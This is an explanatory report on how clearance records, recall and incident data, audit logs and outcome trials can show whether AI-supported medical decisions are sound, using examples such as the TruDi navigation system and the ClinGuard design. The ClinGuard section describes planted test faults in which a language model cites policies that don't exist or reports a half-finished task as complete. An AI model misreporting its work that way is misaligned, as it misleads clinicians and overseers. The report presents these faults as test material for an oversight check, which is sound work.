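# Can audits and patient outcomes show that an AI-supported medical decision is trustworthy?

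## What would it mean for an AI-supported medical decision to be trustworthy and governed?

An AI-enabled medical device is one that relies on a model to work. It is often software with no hardware of its own. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data. The input might be an X-ray or a set of blood results, and the output might be a box around a shadow on a lung, a risk score or a paragraph of text.

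The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices goes back to 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Later that year the government told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the number had passed 1,500. Most reached the market through clearance, which is permission to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

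The Congressional Research Service points out that American regulators make that judgement at one point in time and expect the device to stay largely unchanged afterwards, whereas makers of AI-enabled devices expect to keep changing them. Patients are treated later, sometimes years later, in hospitals that may have had no part in the original test. What evidence would show that a decision made there with the device is still sound, and is the patient better off for it?

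An AI-supported decision here means a diagnosis, referral, treatment or other clinical choice in which someone used a device's output or could have used it. For example, a radiologist who sees a box the device has drawn on a scan and ignores it has still made an AI-supported decision.

### The device, the clinician and the hospital

The most familiar use of AI in medical decisions is reading images. In September 2026 the company DeepHealth received clearance for software that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A radiologist looks at the same X-ray and decides what to report.

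A deterioration alert uses hospital records instead of images. It combines measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into a running estimate of the risk that a ward patient will suddenly get worse, and it warns a nurse or doctor when the estimate crosses a threshold. Some software of this general type does not need FDA review, because Congress excluded certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a device. One criterion for exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

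Aidoc's First Read, a generative tool, analyses a chest X-ray and drafts the text of a preliminary report. It received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA in June 2026, as reported in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A competing product got the same status in November, according to the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a maker closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell. When MedTech Dive asked, the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. One difficulty is that a generative model can produce far more outputs than anyone can test one by one. Some generative features reach patients without review. Dexcom added one to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to offer personalised wellness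 advice, and said that the feature needed no submission to the agency.

In ordinary use, none of these products determines a patient's care by itself. Suppose a deterioration alert goes off at night. The maker chose the training data and built the model. The hospital connected the laboratory feed and accepted or changed the threshold. It also decided whether the alert goes to the ward nurse or an emergency team, and how many nurses work nights. The nurse decides whether to believe the alert. The same software can lead to different care if the hospital or the nurse chooses differently.

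In guidance with its American and Canadian counterparts, the British medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) asks developers to focus on the performance of "the human-AI team", a principle repeated in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). In *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World*, a review of the ethical and legal literature, Bailo, Nittari and colleagues (2026) argue that performance during development cannot establish safety on its own, because what counts as safe enough changes with the mix of patients, the workflow, the data feeds and the frequency of updates.

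### Why one accuracy figure does not travel

The mix of patients deserves a worked example, because its effect is large and people tend to guess it wrong.

Suppose a device reads chest X-rays and flags those showing a collapsed lung. To test it, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available determination of which patients really had a collapsed lung. This could be a CT scan on the same day. The regulators' principles reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Global regulators unveil initiative on development of safe AI* include choosing reference datasets by the best available methods. The choice of reference standard limits what a test can prove. If the standard is a panel of radiologists looking at the same X-ray, the test can show only that the device agrees with the panel.

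Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device does not flag. Suppose the device achieves 90% on both, and two hospitals buy it. Hospital A takes in many injured people, and 10% of the patients it X-rays have a collapsed lung, compared with 2% at hospital B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
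|---|---|---|
| Have a collapsed lung | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 18 of 116 (15.5%) |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

The share of flagged people who have the condition is the positive predictive value, and it is what a clinician looking at a flag wants to know. In general:

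positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition.

The device is the same at both hospitals, and its accuracy, the share of patients it gets right, is 90% at each. Yet a flag is wrong half the time at hospital A and more than five times in six at hospital B. Staff at B could reasonably start to ignore the flags, including the 18 that are correct. The absence of a flag is more reassuring at B, where the device misses 2 of the 884 patients it leaves unflagged, compared with 10 of 820 at A. A pr​ogram that never flagged anyone would be useless, but its accuracy at hospital B would be higher than the device's, at about 98%.

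The example optimistically assumes that the device's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% everywhere. In practice they can change too. Hospital B may see smaller collapses that are harder to spot, or use an older X-ray machine. Similar changes can happen over time within one hospital, which is called drift. A device that gives a percentage risk instead of a flag can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that the risks it gives do not match how often the event happens.

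A brochure's "90% accurate" figure applies to the patients in the maker's test, so a hospital still has to find out how accurate the AI is for its own patients.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a device, while trustworthiness is whether the device and the people who run it deserve that reliance. Either can exist without the other. A radiologist at hospital B may, after many false flags, distrust a device that performs exactly as its maker promised. A colleague elsewhere may have come to trust one whose sensitivity has halved since it was installed.

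Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues observe in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* that writers on medical AI often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. This matters because it affects what people accept as evidence. A survey of trust can record both radiologists' attitudes perfectly without showing whether either attitude fits the facts. To learn that, someone has to compare the device's outputs with a reference standard and look at how the hospital runs it.

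*Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, by Saad, Dias and colleagues, reports a survey of ten developers and data scientists on a European project to predict Parkinson's disease. They rated the importance of items from a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. Accuracy and privacy were in the top band, with scores between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10, while traceability and general safety scored between 5.0 and 5.8. Saad and colleagues treat the survey as an internal exercise in setting priorities and claim nothing wider. Even a much larger survey could show only what developers consider important, not whether a patient's Parkinson's risk score is right, which is what the patient wants to know.

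Goisauf and colleagues would draw this line less sharply. Drawing on a two-day workshop of 14 academic experts in Berlin in 2022, they conclude that trustworthiness is a relational process involving people, their expertise and their institutions, rather than a feature of a tool. They are partly right, because a patient cannot inspect a model and has to rely on the hospital to have done so. But it is hard to design a test that a relationship could fail. Asking whether both the device and the people who run it deserve reliance keeps most of the insight and gives an outsider something to check.

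Trust still matters, because a device that everyone ignores cannot help anyone. A hospital should want appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians accept the device's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones.

### Five conditions of a governed decision

If trustworthiness extends to the people who run a device, there has to be some way of saying what running it properly involves. A decision counts as governed when it meets five conditions:

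1. The hospital knows which version of the device produced the output.
2. The clinician used the device for a purpose and a type of patient that its authorisation covers.
3. The hospital has current evidence of how well that version performs on patients like this one.
4. A named person has the authority and the practical means to intervene, by overriding the output or switching the device off.
5. When someone finds a fault, the people responsible act on it.

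This working definition is based on what regulators and professional bodies ask for, but it is not an agreed standard. The second condition follows from authorisation, since the FDA assesses a device for a stated intended use. The first and third draw on MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, whose principles call for developers to tell users about modifications and to monitor deployed models in real-world use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, covers more of a device's working life. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate sections on deployment, monitoring, real-world performance and retirement ("sunsetting").

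The fourth and fifth draw more on advice for hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that hospitals should identify who is responsible for monitoring AI locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. One of the guidance's seven elements is reporting safety events, though Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* describes that reporting as voluntary.

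The conditions also match the ways things go wrong. Bailo and colleagues list untracked model updates, sudden drops in performance for particular patient groups, and uncertainty about who can pause or retire a system once harm appears. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that many questions remain about who is responsible for keeping performance from degrading. Owens thinks it is the vendor's job, but said "that's not always happening."

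Others have drawn up different lists. The regulators have ten principles, the Joint Commission seven elements and the European checklist seven requirements, and some of these, such as privacy and environmental impact, are not among the five conditions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of 29 researchers in Hanover, where the problems that emerged included the lack of a common terminology and the difficulty of choosing adequate measures. The argument for the shorter list is that each condition concerns one decision about one patient, and someone can check whether it was met. A hospital could meet all five conditions for one decision and fail the first for the next because nobody recorded an update made in between.

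### Three separate claims

People who call a medical AI product "proven" may mean any of three things. The first is that the device performs well, meaning that its outputs agree with the reference standard in the patients it serves. The second is that the decision is under control, meaning that it meets the five conditions. The third is that patients benefit, meaning that fewer of them die, become disabled or return to hospital than would have without the device. Evidence for the third claim is by far the scarcest. Lunde (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 were tested on patient outcomes.

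The claims need separate evidence, because a good device in a well-run hospital may still not help anybody. Three imaginary hospitals, each with a deterioration alert, illustrate this.

The alert at the first hospital performs well. It identifies nine in ten of the patients who are about to get worse and raises few false alarms. But nobody controls it, because the maker changed the software in March without telling the hospital and nobody has the authority to turn it off. No patient benefits from it either, because the warnings go to a pager in a drawer.

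Every decision at the second hospital is governed. A committee knows which version of the alert is in use and reviews its results every month, and a named doctor can shut it down. The results are mediocre, with four in ten cases missed, so the doctor has told staff to keep up their usual rounds and treat a warning only as an extra prompt. Patients fare just as they did before the hospital bought the alert.

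At the third hospital, most of the alarms are false and nobody keeps track of the device's version or results. But each alarm brings a nurse to a bedside, where nurses notice other problems, such as an infected drip or a patient who has stopped drinking. Fewer patients end up in intensive care as a result, even though the device performs badly and nobody governs it. If the next update reduces the number of alarms, this benefit may disappear without anyone at the hospital knowing why.

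## What does clearance show, and what has gone wrong with cleared devices?

A maker can get a device cleared without showing that patients do better with it, and usually without testing it on patients.

### Three routes to the American market

In the clearance route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, the maker shows that a new device has the same purpose as an older one, the "predicate", and uses similar technology. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate goes through De Novo review, where the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. A device that could seriously injure someone needs premarket approval, and the FDA requires clinical evidence before the maker can sell it.

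Very few AI devices go through the harder routes. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 came through clearance, 22 through De Novo review and 2 through premarket approval, and the other 2 were exempt.

Suppose the FDA clears device B because it resembles an earlier device, A (its "predicate"), and then clears device C because it resembles B. If A's maker never tested it on patients, it's possible that nobody has tested any of the three on patients. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that about a third of cleared AI devices descend from devices without AI. Windecker and colleagues point out that the rules even allow a maker to cite a predicate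 that the predicate's manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

The route also affects how much an outsider can learn about a device. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found no safety assessment results for 73% of the cleared devices, compared with 45% of the De Novo devices, of which there were only 20. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance on choosing predicates and on when a clearance application needs clinical data, but it had not finalised the drafts when MedTech Dive checked in 2025.

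In the European Union a device needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets European rules. There is no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark, so the counts in this section are all from the United States.

### What the public documents contain

A clinical performance study runs the device on data from real patients and compares its output with a reference standard. Windecker and colleagues found that such a study was reported for 505 of the 903 devices they reviewed (55.9%). For another 218, the maker stated that it had done no such study, and for the remaining 180, the documents did not show whether one had been done.

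The 505 studies vary a lot in what they can prove. In a retrospective study, researchers run the device on stored records, which is quick but doesn't show how it performs when a busy clinician uses it. In a prospective study, they enrol patients as they arrive and follow a plan fixed beforehand. Windecker and colleagues counted 193 retrospective studies, 41 prospective studies without randomisation, and 12 that assigned patients at random. The makers didn't disclose the design of the other 259, more than half the total.

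Most of the performance scores that makers published were above 80%. But of the 505 devices that had a clinical study, only 183 came with a figure for sensitivity and 176 with one for specificity. A hospital needs both figures, along with how common the condition is among its own patients, to work out how often a flag will be right. For about two-thirds of these devices, a buyer could not have worked that out from the FDA's public documents.

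Accuracy is also the best-documented part. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched the summaries of devices cleared from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. They counted a subgroup analysis as evidence of fairness, for example, and a stress test or a check on missing data as evidence of robustness. They required some attention to how clinicians work with the device as evidence of usability, and something like version logs or an audit mechanism as evidence of traceability.

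Their percentages need a correction. They began with 1,105 summaries and dropped 586 because those contained no relevant evidence, then calculated percentages from the 519 that remained. If the dropped summaries count as having nothing to report, the shares fall by about half:

| Evidence reported on | Summaries | Share of the 519 kept | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27% |
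| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 4% |

Among the summaries Salih and colleagues kept, the share with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. They note that they measured reporting, so a maker may have tested its device on older women and left the result out of the summary. A hospital that wants to know how the device performs on that group still can't find out unless it gets the maker to share the result.

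### Have only three devices been tested on patient outcomes?

The figure of 3 devices in 1,357 comes from a paper by Lunde and five co-authors in *PLOS Digital Health*.

The researchers took every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then looked up each trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register. They found registered trials for 34 devices. Twelve devices had results on the register and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. They found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

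Next they sorted the 34 by primary endpoint, the main thing each trial set out to measure. In 28 trials it was accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and in 3 it was a process measure such as workflow efficiency. The last 3 measured something that matters to patients directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. (The paper describes all 34 as prospective, although its own table lists four as retrospective.)

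This method could well miss quite a few trials. The FDA's summary describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it will not include a trial that began a year later. This gap is serious because a hospital will often want to test how a device affects patient outcomes only once it can buy the device. The program also read 510(k) pages, while the devices with the most clinical evidence tend to come through the other two routes. Lunde and co-authors acknowledge that they could not open every page in full and did not look for unregistered studies. They also ran a separate automated search of the medical literature, combining device and company names with words such as "mortality", but it would miss an article that called the product "a deep learning algorithm" and did not name the maker.

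Other counts suggest that the 34 is much too low. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies in the FDA's documents for a list that was a third shorter. An earlier analysis of 521 devices, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), counted 148 as prospectively validated and 22 as validated in randomised trials. Counts of publications differ even more. Lin and colleagues searched two databases by device and manufacturer name and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices, whereas Lunde and co-authors counted only articles tied to a registered trial and found them for 12 of 1,357 devices.

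The figure of 3 is better supported. Lin and colleagues also found 3 devices with patient outcomes in the FDA summaries, even though they used an older list and a looser definition that included vital signs. This suggests that makers almost never put evidence on patient outcomes in the FDA's public record. It would be wrong to conclude that only three devices have ever had an outcome trial, because trials that started after clearance are a separate body of evidence. These numbers also don't show that AI devices are worse than others, since Lunde and co-authors had no comparison group of ordinary devices.

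### The 9% with a "surveillance plan"

Another popular statistic is that only 9% of AI devices have a plan for surveillance after they go on sale. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite it from a recent review to argue for better monitoring, in the opening paragraph of *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

That review, which covered 692 cleared devices, instead reported that 9.0% of the approvals contained a prospective *study* for post-market surveillance. A maker can have a plan for collecting complaints and checking performance every quarter without running a prospective study, and it may never publish the plan. The FDA also has monitoring arrangements that the public cannot see, as Lunde and co-authors note. The 9% reflects only what reviewers found in public documents, so the other 91% may still be monitored. But a study described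 in an approval document may never be finished, so the figure could also overstate how much monitoring takes place.

The case that Dolin and colleagues make for monitoring doesn't depend on the number. But anyone who repeats it should say "study".

### Two studies of recalls

If weak evidence at clearance matters, faults should appear later in the devices cleared on it. Recalls are one place to look for them. In the United States, a recall can correct a product without removing it, so a software patch may count as one.

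Several groups have matched the FDA's list of AI devices to recall records. Two of them estimated whether devices with less clinical evidence are recalled more often: Lee, Kramer and colleagues in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and Ren, Zheng and colleagues in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

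| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| What they estimated | Odds of any recall | Rate of recall over time |
| Devices compared | No reported validation against some | Study information missing against study reported |
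| Ratio (95% interval) | 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

Lee and colleagues say the 43% is about double the figure for all cleared devices, but it measures how early the recalls came, not how many there were. It also counts recalls rather than devices, and one device can be recalled many times. In Lin and colleagues' data, a single product accounted for 27 of 113 recalls. When Lee and colleagues counted by device, they found that 96.6% had gone a full year without a recall and 91.8% had gone five years.

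Diagnostic or measurement errors, rather than mechanical faults, caused 109 of the 182 events. Most of the recalled products had no reported clinical validation. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, the paper's corresponding author, told MedTech Dive that the absence of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls." The second study offers a chance to test that causal claim.

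Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those where this information was missing. After adjustment for other features of the devices, the recall rate for devices with missing information was only 39% higher than for devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39).

The interval around that number runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower than that of devices with a study to three and a half times as high. A conventional analysis would report no clear difference. Ren and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which give a probability for each possible size of the effect, and they reported "increased risk" whenever the probability that the ratio exceeded 1 was at least 80%. A finding of "increased risk" can therefore have up to a 20% chance of being wrong.

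Hardware is a likely reason the threefold difference shrank. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device, such as a scanner, but only 2.1% of standalone software. This was the strongest association in the adjusted model, with a ratio of 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes a battery that ran down too soon, a probe handle that could crack and a lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A clinical study of an algorithm would not have detected the problem with the grease. If scanners are recalled more often and also come with fewer clinical studies, then devices without studies will have more recalls even if the studies make no difference. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware.

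However, Ren and colleagues also adjusted for the problems that users and makers reported after sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to a device that people misuse, and that misuse leads to a recall, then holding misuse constant would hide part of the effect they wanted to measure. Their statistical method also deliberately pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid false alarms, and they had only 43 recalled devices to work with. The two intervals overlap for most of their length.

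So the second study doesn't refute Dai, but it leaves unproven the claim that missing validation causes recalls. The two datasets also can't independently confirm each other, because both come from nearly the same FDA list. The cleanest test would compare standalone software with and without clinical studies, but makers had recalled only 14 of those 664 products.

Recalls are also an imperfect sign of danger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Dai and colleagues suspect that investors push these firms to launch too early. Large firms may also have more units in use and more staff looking for faults. If a small company fixes an error in a routine update without calling it a recall, the error doesn't appear in the recall data.

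### How an incident becomes a report

The FDA's public database of device incidents is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and nurses can report voluntarily. For some devices, manufacturers may summarize malfunctions together instead of reporting each one separately.

The chest X-ray device from the earlier example misses 10 of the 100 collapsed lungs at hospital A. For one of those misses to reach the database, a doctor has to discover that the lung had collapsed, find out that software had read the X-ray, suspect the software and not just the radiologist, and take the time to write to the maker or the FDA. Most people would not complete all of these steps. A missed finding is also less likely to be reported than a machine that catches fire, because it looks just like a normal scan. The plan for the systematic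 review *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* predicted especially few reports of indirect harms, which happen when someone acts on a wrong output.

Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for the 691 devices they studied: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and 1 death. All the reports concerned 36 devices. It is hard to believe that the other 655, or 95% of the total, never went wrong.

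Ren and colleagues searched both MAUDE and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 826 devices. Makers had nonetheless recalled 22 of those devices, half of all the recalled devices in the study. Some makers may have found the fault themselves before it caused an incident. Even so, the data suggest that a hospital relying on these two sources would have had no warning for half of the devices later recalled.

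The information that does get reported is often of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of incident reports on 823 devices, describes missing columns and vague or misleading entries. The reports contain nothing on the data used to train and validate the model, which is where the study argues the most significant AI risks arise. Someone reading a report of a missed diagnosis can't tell whether the patient belonged to a group that the training data left out.

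### Injuries in the operating room

Reuters reporters went through these files and counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of these mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious cases involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device, which had been on sale for about three years. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least 10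 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong place. One patient reportedly leaked spinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients suffered strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One plaintiff claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change, and one alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or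 its AI and any injury.

Integra is right about the limits of incident reports. The FDA itself warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same event, and that they aren't enough on their own to assign blame. The count of reports also comes without a count of operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, the rise from 8 reports to 100 would mean much less. News of the AI feature may also have made people quicker to report. Without more information, the reports can't show whether the AI was at fault, but a rise this large is a good reason to investigate.

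Two other cases in the investigation involve no reported injuries. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked the company to do anything.

The other case concerns Medtronic's implanted heart monitors. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters, the source for Tuoi Tre News, that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and found only one event that the device had missed. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" was behind some incidents. Medtronic's account may well be correct, and its review shows that a company with the underlying recordings can settle questions that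 the reports alone leave open. But Medtronic declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so patients and their doctors have to rely on the company's own judgement about the other 15.

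## What records would show that one decision was governed when it was made?

Medtronic could answer the complaints about its heart monitors because it still had the recordings. To explain a single decision, a hospital also needs records of what it did, as well as what the device did.

Suppose a 61-year-old woman has a chest X-ray for a cough that won't go away. Software checks the image and flags nothing, and a radiologist reports it as normal. Eighteen months later a CT scan shows lung cancer. A second radiologist sees a faint shadow on the old X-ray, and the patient asks what went wrong.

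The software may have missed the shadow, or the radiologist may have dismissed the software's mark. The image may never have reached the software. The hospital may have bought a device that detects only collapsed lungs, in which case the missing flag gave no information about cancer. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and people can't establish from memory which one occurred.

### Working the case back

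The table lists each item a reviewer would need to recover and the condition of a governed decision that it helps to check. The details are invented.

| Item | In this case | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Device and model version | Version 4.2, installed three weeks earlier | 1. Known version |
| Threshold | Flags scores of 0.60 or more (maker's default: 0.45) | 1. Known version |
| Input | Front-view X-ray, adult patient, received 09:16 | 2. Authorised use |
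| Authorised use | Finding lung nodules on front-view X-rays of adults | 2. Authorised use |
| Latest performance check | Four months earlier, on version 4.1 | 3. Current evidence |
| What the radiologist saw and did | Image with no box and no score; reported as normal | 4. Person able to intervene |
| Who could have stopped the device | The head of radiology, by name | 4. Person able to intervene |
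| Output | Score of 0.52, so no flag | 5. Faults acted on |
| Earlier complaints | Two missed nodules since the update; nobody replied | 5. Faults acted on |

The threshold is grouped with the software version because changing the threshold makes the same software behave like a different device. The output is grouped with faults because nobody can recognise a fault without the output.

The score and the threshold show that the device rated the shadow above the maker's default cut-off, but the hospital had raised the cut-off, perhaps to reduce false flags. A reviewer who knew only that no flag appeared would conclude that the device had missed the tumour. The decision also fails two conditions, because nobody had checked version 4.2 at this hospital and nobody had followed up the complaints. It would have failed them even if the patient had turned out to be healthy.

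In practice, these items are scattered across the image archive, the maker's servers, the IT department and a committee's minutes. Electronic health records log which member of staff opened what and when. But in *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out that those logs don't capture the use of AI models, and that no broadly adopted standard does. They propose a standard called MedLog, in which every run of a model creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal working, outputs, outcomes and feedback. An X-ray is too large to copy into the log, so the record holds an identifier for finding it.

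The software writes the first part of a MedLog record before the model produces anything, so a partial record exists even after a crash. It adds the outcome when it is known, eighteen months later for this patient. MedLog would supply most of the table, but none of its nine fields covers the latest local performance check or the person who could have switched the device off. The hospital would have to link those records itself.

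### Making a record hard to alter

Someone could change a record over eighteen months, and a cancer diagnosis may give them a motive. One defence is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. If the radiologist corrects the report, the correction is added as a new entry and the original is kept.

An administrator may still be able to get around that rule, so designers add a way of noticing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single pixel of an X-ray gives a completely different one. To chain the log together, the software includes the previous entry's hash when it calculates the next:

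hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If entry 500 records the woman's X-ray and someone changes the score from 0.52 to 0.12, the hash of entry 500 will no longer match the one stored in entry 501. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

Hashes can also link the decision to what produced it. Entry 500 might contain hashes of the image, the software package and the policy document that set the threshold at 0.60. If the hospital later produces a policy with a threshold of 0.45 and says it was in force that day, that policy's hash won't match the one in entry 500.

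*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test of such a chain. The researchers wrote four records and altered the first, and the check detected the change. They also note that the check can't detect the removal of the most recent entries, because a shortened chain is still valid. A person with full control of the system could also rewrite everything from, say, entry 500 onwards and recalculate the hashes.

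The hospital can fix this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control. If a regional health authority holds the hash of entry 800, nobody can rewrite or remove that entry or any earlier one undetected. Entries added after the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection.

Even with all of this, an entry can be false. If a failed update leaves version 4.1 running while the device reports 4.2, the chain will preserve the wrong version number.

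### ClinGuard, a worked design

A group based at Duke University has put these pieces together. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a system for coordinating care rather than reading images. Their main example is finding a nursing facility for a patient who is ready to leave hospital. (Three of them have applied for a patent on the underlying methods.)

A language model gathers the documents and drafts the referral, but it cannot send anything. Separate fixed-rule software compares the draft with a frozen copy of the patient's data and with the policies in force. It then approves the draft, returns it for revision, or blocks it and alerts a named person.

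Each case leaves a decision record containing the event that started the process, the frozen data, the evidence consulted, the rules applied with their versions, the options rejected and why, the people who had to sign off, and what happened next. A compact entry in a hash-chained log binds the data, the draft, the verdict and the action. The assurance software signs each entry, and the record identifies the exact build of the checking software. ClinGuard also calls for regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside witness.

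The frozen data would be especially useful for the missed cancer. They record what anyone could have known on the day, so a reviewer can't judge the radiologist by a CT scan taken eighteen months later.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, ClinGuard's checks and logging took less than 1% of the total time, most of which was spent waiting for the language model. Verifying a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. The researchers also planted five kinds of fault in drafts, such as citing a policy that didn't exist or reporting a half-finished task as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in drafts for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in drafts based on real, retrospective hospital records.

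These rates are weak evidence of how well the software catches everyday errors, because the researchers derived the faults from the rules it checks. The lowest rate was 56.5%, for missing prerequisites in the synthetic data. The undamaged drafts also lacked required documents, so the software objected to both versions. No draft in the tests reached approval, partly because of missing forms, so the tests show ClinGuard stopping bad referrals but include no example of it approving a good one.

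Nobody has yet used the system in live care. The researchers tested only one language model, so they don't know how well the design would work with a different one, and they don't claim that it benefits patients. They plan a randomised trial at Duke that will measure how long placements take and how often staff have to redo the work.

### Changing a device without losing track of it

In the invented case, the hospital was running a version that nobody had checked there. Makers generally lock a model when they start selling it, and a significant change normally needs a new submission to the regulator. A change control plan lets the regulator authorise certain changes in advance. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe the permitted changes, state how the maker will test each one and what counts as a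 pass, and assess the benefits and risks.

A public example is Fibresolve, which analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a group that includes staff of the maker, IMVARIA, describe the first update:

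1. **Permitted change.** Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath.
2. **Test.** The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The developers had kept these patients out of training.
3. **Acceptance limit.** Version 2 had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also had to show that it was not worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more on either measure.
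4. **Rollback.** If age, sex or lung capacity is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

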